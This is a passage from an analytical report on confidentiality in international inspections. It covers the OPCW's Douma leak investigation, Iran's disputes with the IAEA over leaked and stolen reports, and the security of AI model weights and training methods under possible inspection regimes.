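In 2023 the new team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. It also tested the theory that opposition forces had planted the cylinders and could not substantiate it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. These findings are better evidence against Henderson's conclusion than anything in the dispute over the leak, although they come from the same organisation, and Syria and Russia refused to cooperate.

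### What the investigators found

The OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the assessment appeared and escorted him out of the building. In July 2019 Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü, opened an investigation under the OPCW's breach procedure. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, searched email records and finished in February 2020. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to Henderson as "Inspector A" and to Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist, as "Inspector B", although both names soon became public.

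Henderson had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus. He took measurements, helped process the cylinders and later made an inventory of the information about them that was classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's top tier. In July 2018, according to the investigators, he contacted companies about an engineering study without authorisation, and the mission's leader told him to stop. The next month he engaged university professors anyway and led them to believe that they were working officially for the OPCW. He later obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction, after promising to give the university only open-source material.

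Henderson gave the professors a USB drive, on which the investigators found documents and images that had been Highly Protected when he handed it over. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

Henderson made the inventory, so he presumably had permission to read much of this material. The OPCW's rules on copying were supposed to stop an authorised reader from taking it out of the building, but they failed.

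Whelan belonged to the mission and wrote most of the first draft of its interim report, but he never went to Douma because he had not completed the training for field work. The investigators' case against him was mainly that, after he left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information, which some of them had no need to know. He also knew about Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, even though Henderson finished it months after Whelan had left.

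Neither man gave evidence. Henderson refused to take part, while Whelan asked about the scope of the investigation and set conditions that the OPCW would not accept. Henderson also refused to name the colleagues who had seen his assessment, so the investigators could not establish who had sent it to the website, in the leak that prompted the investigation. After seven months, they had evidence that two people had broken the rules.

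The OPCW nevertheless called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and "serious", mainly because others had used Henderson's assessment to question its competence and credibility. The published report identifies no witness, company or government that the disclosures harmed. Arias censured Whelan and barred him from ever working for the OPCW again.

### The inspectors' case

Whelan's main complaint concerned a trip to Germany in June 2018, when he and colleagues consulted military toxicologists. Maté, a journalist who has campaigned for the inspectors for years, writes in *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026) that the toxicologists thought the victims had collapsed and foamed at the mouth too quickly for chlorine to have killed them. The head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time recorded that they had also raised the possibility of a staged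 attack. Whelan's draft included the toxicologists' opinion, but the final report mentioned neither it nor the trip.

Whelan also objected that the report left out a finding about trichlorophenols, chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site. He maintains that their levels were no different from those expected in the natural environment.

Whelan first took these complaints to Arias. He wrote in March 2019 and, by his own account, received no reply. When he asked for a meeting in April, the chief of cabinet suggested that he send another letter by post. Arias answered in June, after Henderson's assessment had leaked, and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two colleagues who had been with him in Germany and asked them to help him reach Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with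 this person".

In October 2019, Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents the following month. The panel supported him, but its organisers had chosen people likely to be sympathetic, according to Al-Bab, a website that rejects the claims of a staged attack.

The documents also revived an argument about Whelan's draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW published 34 of them as an interim report. Maté says senior officials tried to replace the draft with one that falsely claimed evidence of a chemical attack, and that Whelan stopped them at the last minute. The OPCW says Whelan agreed in writing to the interim report it released. Both accounts could be true, since he may have blocked one text and accepted another. The draft listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation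 for the deaths, but it did not conclude that the attack was staged.

According to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters* (2019), Arias told member states in November 2019 that individuals in any thorough inquiry express subjective views. He was harsher in February 2020, when he presented the investigators' findings. He denied that the two men were whistleblowers, called them "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and described their conclusions as "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". He also argued that their information was clearly incomplete. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, when neither man was working on it.

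This is a good argument against Henderson, who had not seen the outside experts' work on the cylinders. It is weaker against Whelan, because the toxicologists gave their opinion while he was still on the team. Later evidence may have outweighed that opinion, but the final report could have explained how. The team that reported in 2023 consulted a toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only witness accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos of the dead.

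In Whelan's later legal case, the OPCW complained that his letters to Arias contained information from the toxicologists that was "classified as OPCW Highly Protected" and that the final report had left out. This confirms that the mission consulted the toxicologists and left their information out. Maté treats the complaint as a confession to a cover-up, but it gives no reason for the omission.

It is also strange that the OPCW would object to a letter to its own Director-General, who makes the final decision on who needs to know what. The objection may have been that Whelan still had the information after leaving, or that he sent it insecurely. But if his account is right, the chief of cabinet had told him to send the letter by post.

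### Syria's questions

In April 2020 the Permanent Mission of Syria to the OPCW (2020) sent the Secretariat eleven questions about the investigation. Syria was accused of the attack and wanted to discredit the Douma report, but some of its questions were reasonable, such as why the OPCW had investigated the leak without addressing the leaked documents' contents.

The Secretariat replied that the investigators had to determine whether staff had violated their duty of confidentiality, and that assessing the content was outside their scope. When Arias presented their findings at a briefing, he also claimed that the two men's conclusions were wrong. Because of the investigation's limited scope, its findings could not support that claim, and he had to rely on the mission's own work.

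Syria also asked why Henderson had committed a breach by consulting professors when the mission had also consulted outside experts. The Secretariat answered that it had authorised the mission's consultations and protected the information, whereas Henderson had acted without valid authorisation and used a private email account. That distinction is sound as a matter of confidentiality. But the Secretariat's reply did not address Syria's request for the three experts' reports, with names and addresses removed, so that others could compare them with Henderson's assessment.

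It also did not resolve an argument over whether Henderson had been a member of the team. Syria said that a Secretariat notification of 27 April 2018 had added him. The Secretariat repeated that only Whelan had been a member and did not mention the notification. Henderson's formal status matters less than either side suggested, because the investigators accepted that he had gone to sites with the mission and taken measurements.

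When Syria proposed an open debate on Douma, only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious*. The split probably reflects political alliances as much as views of the evidence.

### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes involving international organisations such as the OPCW. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025, but the ruling attracted little attention until Maté published an article by Whelan about it on 30 April 2026.

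Sources that disagree about most of the Douma case agree on the main points of the ruling. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, which is sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the tribunal found the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process before punishing him. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. Al-Bab, which is not sympathetic to Whelan, gives the same grounds and damages, and adds that he had originally sought €350,000.

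By both accounts, the tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma. Neither account mentions a finding on whether Whelan had disclosed confidential information to people who had no need to know it. His supporters are right that the OPCW punished him unlawfully, but the ruling does not show that he was right about chlorine or that he followed the confidentiality rules.

It is unclear whether the tribunal also wanted the investigation report withdrawn. Al-Bab understood that it did, but Maté mentions only the decision against Whelan. The report was still on the OPCW's website in spring 2026. In it, the OPCW says it conducted the investigation with "objectivity and due process", a claim that is hard to defend after the ruling.

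Arias was in an awkward position because he had received Whelan's complaints about the Douma report, then opened the investigation, received its findings and decided the punishment. The policy allows this, and using outside investigators did not change who made the final decision. Whelan waited about six years for someone outside the OPCW to overturn the decision.

### Need to know and dissent

In the Douma case, the inspected state asked for more disclosure, and the secrets were largely the OPCW's own, such as drafts, expert opinions and records of internal disagreements. The most important exception was the identity of witnesses, who could have faced reprisals. The case is therefore only limited evidence of how well the OPCW protects a factory's secrets, though a USB drive full of Highly Protected files is a reason for concern.

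The need-to-know rule put the dissenters in a difficult position. Inspectors who leave an investigation lose access to later evidence, so managers can dismiss their objections as uninformed. Whelan could not check whether the mission had found a good answer to the toxicologists, and he risked a breach if he asked the wrong colleague. The rule still has a purpose, because investigators cannot work well if they have to defend every conclusion to former colleagues, and each additional reader makes it more likely that a witness's name will get out. But someone who had access to the whole file and no part in writing the report could have reviewed Whelan's complaint without exposing the file to many more people. The OPCW could also let inspectors attach a classified dissent for the Executive Council to read.

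Outsiders had even less information. According to Al-Bab, which accepts the OPCW's conclusions, the organisation had assumed that people would trust its scientists and consultants without being told how they reached those conclusions. The OPCW kept the toxicologists' reasoning secret, and it became central to the allegations of a cover-up. Publishing it without their names, together with the mission's reasons for giving it little weight, would probably have endangered nobody.

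In 2020 the OPCW announced reforms, all meant to prevent leaks. It made confidentiality training compulsory for the whole Secretariat and required a yearly statement from each employee about their obligations. It also began comparing its confidentiality policy and manual with the practice of six other international organisations, and reviewing whether its code of conduct should impose further duties of secrecy. None of the reforms gave a dissenting inspector a new way to have evidence reviewed. Training might help someone who doesn't know the rules, but Henderson, by the OPCW's own account, had ignored a direct instruction.

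## Iran's disputes with the IAEA over leaked and stolen information

Iran has complained for two decades that confidential reports on its nuclear programme reach the press. The IAEA, in turn, says that Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has also argued that information from inspections helps its enemies attack it.

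### Board reports in the press

The source of a leaked Board report rarely becomes known. In 2003, however, a Western diplomat in Vienna gave Los Angeles Times reporters a 30-page confidential report on Iran's undeclared enrichment work, according to the newspaper's article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

Iran complained formally two years later, in a letter that the agency circulated as INFCIRC/657 (IAEA, *Communication Dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission*, 2005). Iran objected to early press coverage and asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". It was therefore linking leaks to air strikes almost twenty years before the strikes happened.

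Iran protested again in August 2015, after the press obtained the draft arrangement for Parchin, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. In December 2020, Reuters learned from a confidential report that Iran planned to install three more cascades of advanced centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, protested on Twitter, according to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Two months later he sent the long letter, INFCIRC/954, that sets out Iran's reading of the agency's duties.

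In that letter, Gharibabadi objected that the agency's reports listed nuclear material to the gram and described how Iran built and ran its plants. Rounding the figures would not protect much. Suppose a report states that 1,000 centrifuges turned natural uranium into 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent in 90 days. Each kilogram takes about 7.2 separative work units if the leftover uranium still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The plant therefore did

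250 × 7.2 = 1,800 units

of work in 90 days, or about 7,300 units a year, which is 7.3 for each centrifuge. A rival engineer would like to know that number, and it hardly changes if the true output was 250.4 kilograms. But governments need the same number to estimate how quickly a state could make a bomb. At 5,000 to 6,000 units per bomb, this imaginary plant would take eight to ten months.

Iran also complained about former staff, naming Olli Heinonen, the former safeguards chief. It wanted its repeated complaints against him investigated promptly, and wanted to know whether former officials could still log on to the GovAtom website. The letter does not identify anything that Heinonen disclosed. A retired inspector who comments on Iran may be relying on published reports, memory or both, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Heinonen's criticism of the Parchin arrangement drew on his years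 at the agency but revealed nothing about Iran's facilities.

Iran made 13 proposals in the letter. The main ones would work against different kinds of leak.

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave detailed findings out of reports and briefings | Harm from any leaked report | The Board would have less evidence for its decisions |
| Mark reports "confidential" | Careless sharing | A marking does not stop someone who intends to leak |
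| Stop relying on GovAtom and send reports only to Board members | Leaks by most of its 1,000 or more users | Diplomats from Board members can leak too |
| Publish reports only with Iran's consent | Official release of sensitive details | A state could keep findings against it from the public |
| Investigate complaints about current and former staff | Leaks by people who fear discovery | The agency has little power over people who have left |
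| Set up a confidentiality commission | Disputes that drag on without a ruling | It could not make a journalist name a source |

Iran modelled its proposed commission on the OPCW's, which has apparently never handled a real dispute. Iran's version would also have monitored how well the IAEA protected information and recommended improvements. It would at least have let Iran take its complaint about the Secretariat to a separate body. But if another diplomat had passed a report to a newspaper, the commission would have had to rely on that diplomat's government to investigate.

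The agency had offered general assurances before the letter. In an August 2020 joint statement with Iran, it promised to take Iran's security concerns into account and protect all confidential safeguards information under its existing rules. That September, the General Conference's annual resolution on safeguards urged the Director-General to exercise "the highest vigilance".

No detailed public reply to the 13 proposals is known, and no other government is known to have taken up the idea of a commission. In September and November 2025, the IAEA still marked its reports on Iran "for official use only". On 13 November 2026 it sent member states a new report, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described its contents the same day.

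Iran has publicised parts of these reports that help its case. Its public reply to the agency's May 2025 report, published by the IAEA as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), quotes the finding that there was no credible sign of a current undeclared weapons-type programme. The reply also gives figures from the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2024, in which Iran accounted for 1,260 of the 1,895 days that inspectors spent in the 32 states in its category. This fits Iran's view that publication requires its consent, since the information was about Iran. But if every state had that right, the public record would be similarly selective.

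### IAEA documents in Iranian hands

In January 2018 Israeli intelligence took more than 100,000 documents and files from an archive in Tehran, including confidential IAEA reports. Norman and Rasmussen (2022) reported in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* that Iranian officials had annotated these reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors came.

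The documents circulated between 2004 and 2006 among senior military, government and nuclear officials, according to Middle Eastern intelligence officials who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. In several of them, Iranians said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". Days after the newspaper's article, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published eight files as evidence, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). Nobody has publicly established whether an employee, a government or a hacker supplied the originals.

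David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the newspaper that Iran could have used the reports to admit what the agency already knew and better hide the rest. Suppose inspectors have a satellite image of lorries leaving a workshop and an invoice for a vacuum pump that they cannot trace. Their confidential list of questions covers the lorries and the pump but not a second building nearby. A government that obtains the list can admit to the lorries, forge a work order for the pump, and conclude that the second building is probably safe. Its answers will then match the inspectors' evidence, which the inspectors may take as a sign of honesty.

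The IAEA (2025) reported on 31 May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. According to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), these included questions that inspectors intended to ask during future visits. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

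Rafael Grossi, the Director-General, said the matter dated back "a few years", so it is unclear whether he meant the documents from 2004 to 2006 or a later theft. Asked whether the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. If Iran obtained papers that other governments had given the agency, it could have used them to look for the people who supplied the information.

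Iran called the accusation "slanderous" and demanded that the agency withdraw it, because the report offered no proof. It also argued that the agency relied throughout on material fabricated by Israel. Israel has an interest in discrediting Iran, and the documents published in 2022 came from Israeli intelligence. The agency's own statement is more credible, because the agency was admitting that it had failed to protect its secrets and had little to gain from making that up. But without seeing the evidence, outsiders cannot judge how much Iran obtained or when.

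It is also unclear how much the documents helped Iran. The IAEA's report lists several sites where the agency believes Iran removed evidence before inspectors arrived, but Iran seems to have had other reasons to act, or other warnings, at those sites.

| Site | When the agency or the press raised it | Suspected clean-up | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | May 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 |
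| Varamin | August 2019 | January to May 2004 | September 2020 |
| Turquzabad | September 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 |
| Marivan support area | July 2019 | July to December 2019 | August 2020 |

At Varamin, the suspected clean-up ended 15 years before the agency asked about the site. At Marivan, inspectors waited more than a year after asking Iran to stop demolishing buildings. Stolen papers would have helped Iran more in preparing explanations than in deciding which buildings to demolish. Iran denies that it was hiding evidence at any of these places. It says, for instance, that a city road project led to the demolition at Lavisan-Shian and that scrap collectors pulled down the buildings at Marivan.

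### Inspections and the attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution declaring Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations (IAEA, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran says the resolution paved the way for the attacks, according to Iran Daily. Similarly, the agency circulated a critical report on 27 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. Before the attack, Reuters had noted in the Cyprus Mail (2026) that Washington could use the report to argue that Iran was not being open.

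The timing does not prove that the resolution or the report influenced the decision to attack. The agency reports on Iran every quarter, and attacks on this scale take much longer than a day to prepare. Grossi has denied that his report of May 2025 provided diplomatic cover for military action. Governments that wanted a justification could quote the report's criticisms, but they would have had to ignore the statement that the agency had no credible indication of a current undeclared programme.

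In September 2026 Iran made the more serious charge that confidentiality breaches at the agency had exposed sensitive information that others later used to sabotage nuclear plants under safeguards, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the state news agency IRNA. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an online encyclopedia article, repeats Iran's further accusation that the agency gave information to Israel. No known public evidence links a particular inspection document to a particular act of sabotage or air strike. Such evidence might exist in secret, but Iran would have good reason to publish it.

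One way to test the charge is to ask what the attackers could have learned without the agency.

| Target or possible target | How outsiders first learned of it | What inspections could add |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | An Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002 | Number and type of centrifuges, output, building work |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Western intelligence found it before Iran declared it in September 2009 | The same details, from October 2009 |
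| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran told the agency about it in June 2025 | Very little, because inspectors have never visited |
| Command posts, air defences and missile launchers, hit in 2026 | Presumably national intelligence | Nothing, because the agency does not inspect them |

The most telling case is Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain. Western governments already knew about the plant by the time Iran told the agency, when construction was well advanced. Inspectors were due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began in 2025, but they cancelled. In November 2026 the agency reported that it "does not know" the plant's exact location, according to the Associated Press, so it could hardly have disclosed it.

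Information about hidden sites seems to have gone mostly to the IAEA rather than from it. In its reply of June 2025, Iran complained at length that the agency had based its findings on photographs and documents from Israel. Israel was able to take an archive from Tehran and, in 2026, to help kill Iran's supreme leader, so it did not need a Board report to find a uranium plant.

The reports probably did add something about what was inside the declared plants. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, which a satellite or a spy would struggle to do. The agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched up to 60 per cent is 440.9 kilograms. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and at 25 kilograms for each significant quantity,

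440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

This agrees with Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. That figure is more useful for deciding whether to attack than for choosing targets. The leaked report of December 2020 was closer to operational intelligence because it revealed which machines Iran was about to install, though an attacker with informants in the programme may already have known that.

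Iran has a stronger argument about future inspections. Its main plants were well known before the strikes, but now nobody outside Iran can be sure which equipment survived or where the enriched uranium is. Inspectors would first have to find out. If the agency then reported their findings and the report reached the press within hours, it would show the United States and Israel what to bomb next. Iran cites President Trump's repeated public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again.

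In November 2026 the United States also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, according to AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Iran called the offer "repugnant and regrettable", according to AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). In a letter to the IAEA, it stressed the need to keep information about its programme from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". An inspector who had seen the surviving uranium would have exactly the kind of information the United States was offering to pay for, and $20 million is far more than the salary and pension the agency could take away.

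Leaving locations out of written reports would do nothing about this risk, because the inspectors would still know where they had been.

### Access since June 2025

After the first attacks, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspections now need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior political and military officials. Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2025 it said it still abided by its safeguards agreement while taking the new law into account, according to Xinhua's *Iran says still committed to safeguards agreement with IAEA* (2025).

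Grossi tried to reconcile the law with Iran's treaty obligations in the agreement he signed in Cairo in September 2025. He said it covered all facilities in Iran and provided for reports on the bombed sites and the nuclear material there, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said inspectors could not visit nuclear sites until Iran had taken environmental and safety measures. Both statements could be true if the unpublished agreement set out procedures but no date for using them.

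The agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran told Grossi the same day that it considered the agreement terminated (IAEA, 2026). In January the agency warned that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

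Newsday reported that Iran replied on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. By then, the Sentinel Colorado reported, Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction. Iran was therefore refusing access selectively, and the damaged sites it kept closed mattered most.

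The war that began at the end of that month brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By June the agency reported that it could not give the amount, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*. In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections had been approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

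In September 2026 the Board voted to refer the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Gharibabadi, by then a deputy foreign minister, replied that Iran's enemies had attacked safeguarded plants, disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran Dışişleri Bakan Yardımcısı'ndan UAEA Yönetim Kurulu'nda alınan karara tepki*. The following month, Grossi appealed to the Security Council for immediate access.

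None of this had reopened the bombed sites to inspectors by late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

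Confidentiality is now only one of Iran's reasons for refusing access, and probably not the main one. In 2021 Iran asked for changes the agency could have made, such as marking reports differently or letting fewer people read them. In 2026 it said talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and no confidentiality rule can remove that threat.

It is hard to tell how much Iran believes its own complaint about leaks. The 2005 letter suggests that the fear is old and sincere. But Iran was limiting inspections long before anyone bombed it. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and, according to the IAEA, has repeatedly withdrawn its consent to experienced inspectors, mostly in response to other governments' political positions. Iran replies that the safeguards agreement gives it this right and that 125 inspectors remained assigned to the agency's Iran office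 at the end of 2024.

Whether or not the complaint is sincere, Iran risks little by making it. The agency cannot force its way into a site. It also cannot prove that the information it collects will stay secret, since its confidential reports appear in the press on the day it sends them out. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

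## What protecting model weights and training methods requires

No treaty yet provides for international inspections of AI companies, but some companies have begun to admit outsiders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An international inspector with that much access could learn most of what a competitor or rival government would like to know.

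### Four kinds of secret

AI developers mainly need to protect their model weights, training methods, data and customers' information. The table compares these with two secrets that nuclear and chemical inspectors already handle.

| Secret | Size | How an inspection could leak it | What a thief gains | How soon it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About a terabyte for a large model | An illicit copy, a careless backup or a doctored instrument | A working model | Within months commercially; later for harmful uses |
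| Training methods | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Documents, conversations, a glimpse of a screen, an inspector's memory | Better or cheaper models, if the thief can train them | Weeks to years |
| Training data | Many terabytes, but a few pages for the recipe | Samples and lists of sources | Savings on collecting and cleaning data | Slowly, if the data are hard to replace |
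| Customer information | From one message to vast logs | Records of how people use a model | The customers' own secrets | Sometimes never |
| Centrifuge design | A set of drawings | Drawings, photographs, a view of the machines | A head start on an enrichment plant | Decades |
| Chemical process | A few diagrams and a list of conditions | Documents, samples, residues | Cheaper production | Often years |

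Stolen model weights are closer to a finished product than a stolen centrifuge design or chemical process. Someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the machines, obtain uranium and make the plant work, and a chemical company that steals a process needs suitable equipment and raw materials. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of one or two servers with eight AI chips each, which a thief can rent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, points out that the thief can run and modify the model without further research. Modifying it could include removing the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

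Training methods are more like the centrifuge design, because they are useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who lacks these could still sell the methods to someone who has them. Methods can also be worth more than any single model, since a developer can apply them to every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. Anyone who had obtained that technique before it was published could have made all their later models more useful.

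The two secrets also overlap, because an expert who examines the weights can work out some of the training methods. Even a list of a model's layer sizes reveals part of its design.

Much of the raw text developers train on comes from the public internet, so a copy of it would save a competitor some work but reveal little. The more valuable secrets are which sources a developer keeps, how it cleans and mixes them, and which exercises it pays experts to write. An inspector who sees a list of sources learns much of this at once. The developer may also worry that the list will be used in a copyright lawsuit.

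Customer information is different because a leak mainly hurts people who have no part in the inspection. To check how customers use a model, inspectors might ask for logs that contain medical questions, legal documents or another company's source code. The nearest equivalent at a chemical plant is the customer list, which shows what each customer bought, but an AI developer's logs can expose far more.

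### What a limit on outgoing data can protect

The weights' size makes them easier to guard, because a developer can restrict how fast data leaves its building. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each of which takes up one byte. The weights then amount to one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying them takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

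or about 13 minutes. At one megabit a second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Secret | Assumed size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (15 trillion word fragments) | 60 terabytes | 13 hours | 15 years |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Training code (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | 0.002 seconds | 16 seconds |
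| One-page description of a method | 3 kilobytes | Almost no time | 0.02 seconds |

The slower connection gives the developer three months to notice the theft. A thief could halve that time by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would make the model slightly worse. Limiting the connection's speed works only if the weights can't leave by another route. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so guards would also have to check what inspectors carry.

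The same limit barely protects training methods. Inspectors allowed to take away 10 megabytes of findings could remove at most a hundred-thousandth of the weights, but that allowance would also hold more than 3,000 pages of text. An inspector could also memorise the important page and take that information out without using a connection.

Some of the most valuable methods take little information to describe. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought the attention mechanism, the basis of almost all current language models, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

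### The value of training methods

Some of the evidence that training methods matter comes from developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same day that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier.

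Anthropic has some stake in this account, since it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. But the disclosure is more credible because McCandlish used the figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

Outside estimates agree that the computing power needed for a given performance is falling, but they differ widely on how fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on models from 2012 to 2023 that found a fall of about threefold a year. The research group Epoch AI puts it at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, based on the least computing power anyone had used to reach each level of performance among models from 2023 to 2025. In another article,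 Epoch AI calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because they rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

Even with perfect methods, a thief needs a large computing centre to train a leading model. If each AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 chips carry out 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Methods that cut the work sixfold would reduce this to 19 days, or allow the thief to train the same model in 116 days with about 4,200 chips. Stolen methods could therefore undermine a treaty that limited computing power, because a government could build a much stronger model without exceeding its limit.

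These figures cover only the final training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one of its best-known models, but this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

Rapid progress also makes stolen weights less valuable. If the computing power needed to match a model falls sixfold a year, it halves in less than five months. At MIRI's rates it halves in two to three months, so by the time a thief had spent 93 days copying the weights, matching the model from scratch would take at most half the computing power it took when the copying began. The best publicly downloadable models are already only months behind the leading private ones. A stolen model might therefore lose most of its commercial value within a year or so, but it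 would still be able to do whatever made it dangerous, such as finding unpatched software flaws.

A single number can also be sensitive, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers long treated their loss curves as some of their most sensitive secrets because the curves reflect the quality of their data, model designs and algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless published the company's curve and proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on progress. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Developers may therefore agree to declare some secrets for a good enough reason, as chemical companies declare their production figures.

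AI developers are less willing to reveal the methods themselves. In autumn 2026 the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and could redact anything that was not public. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

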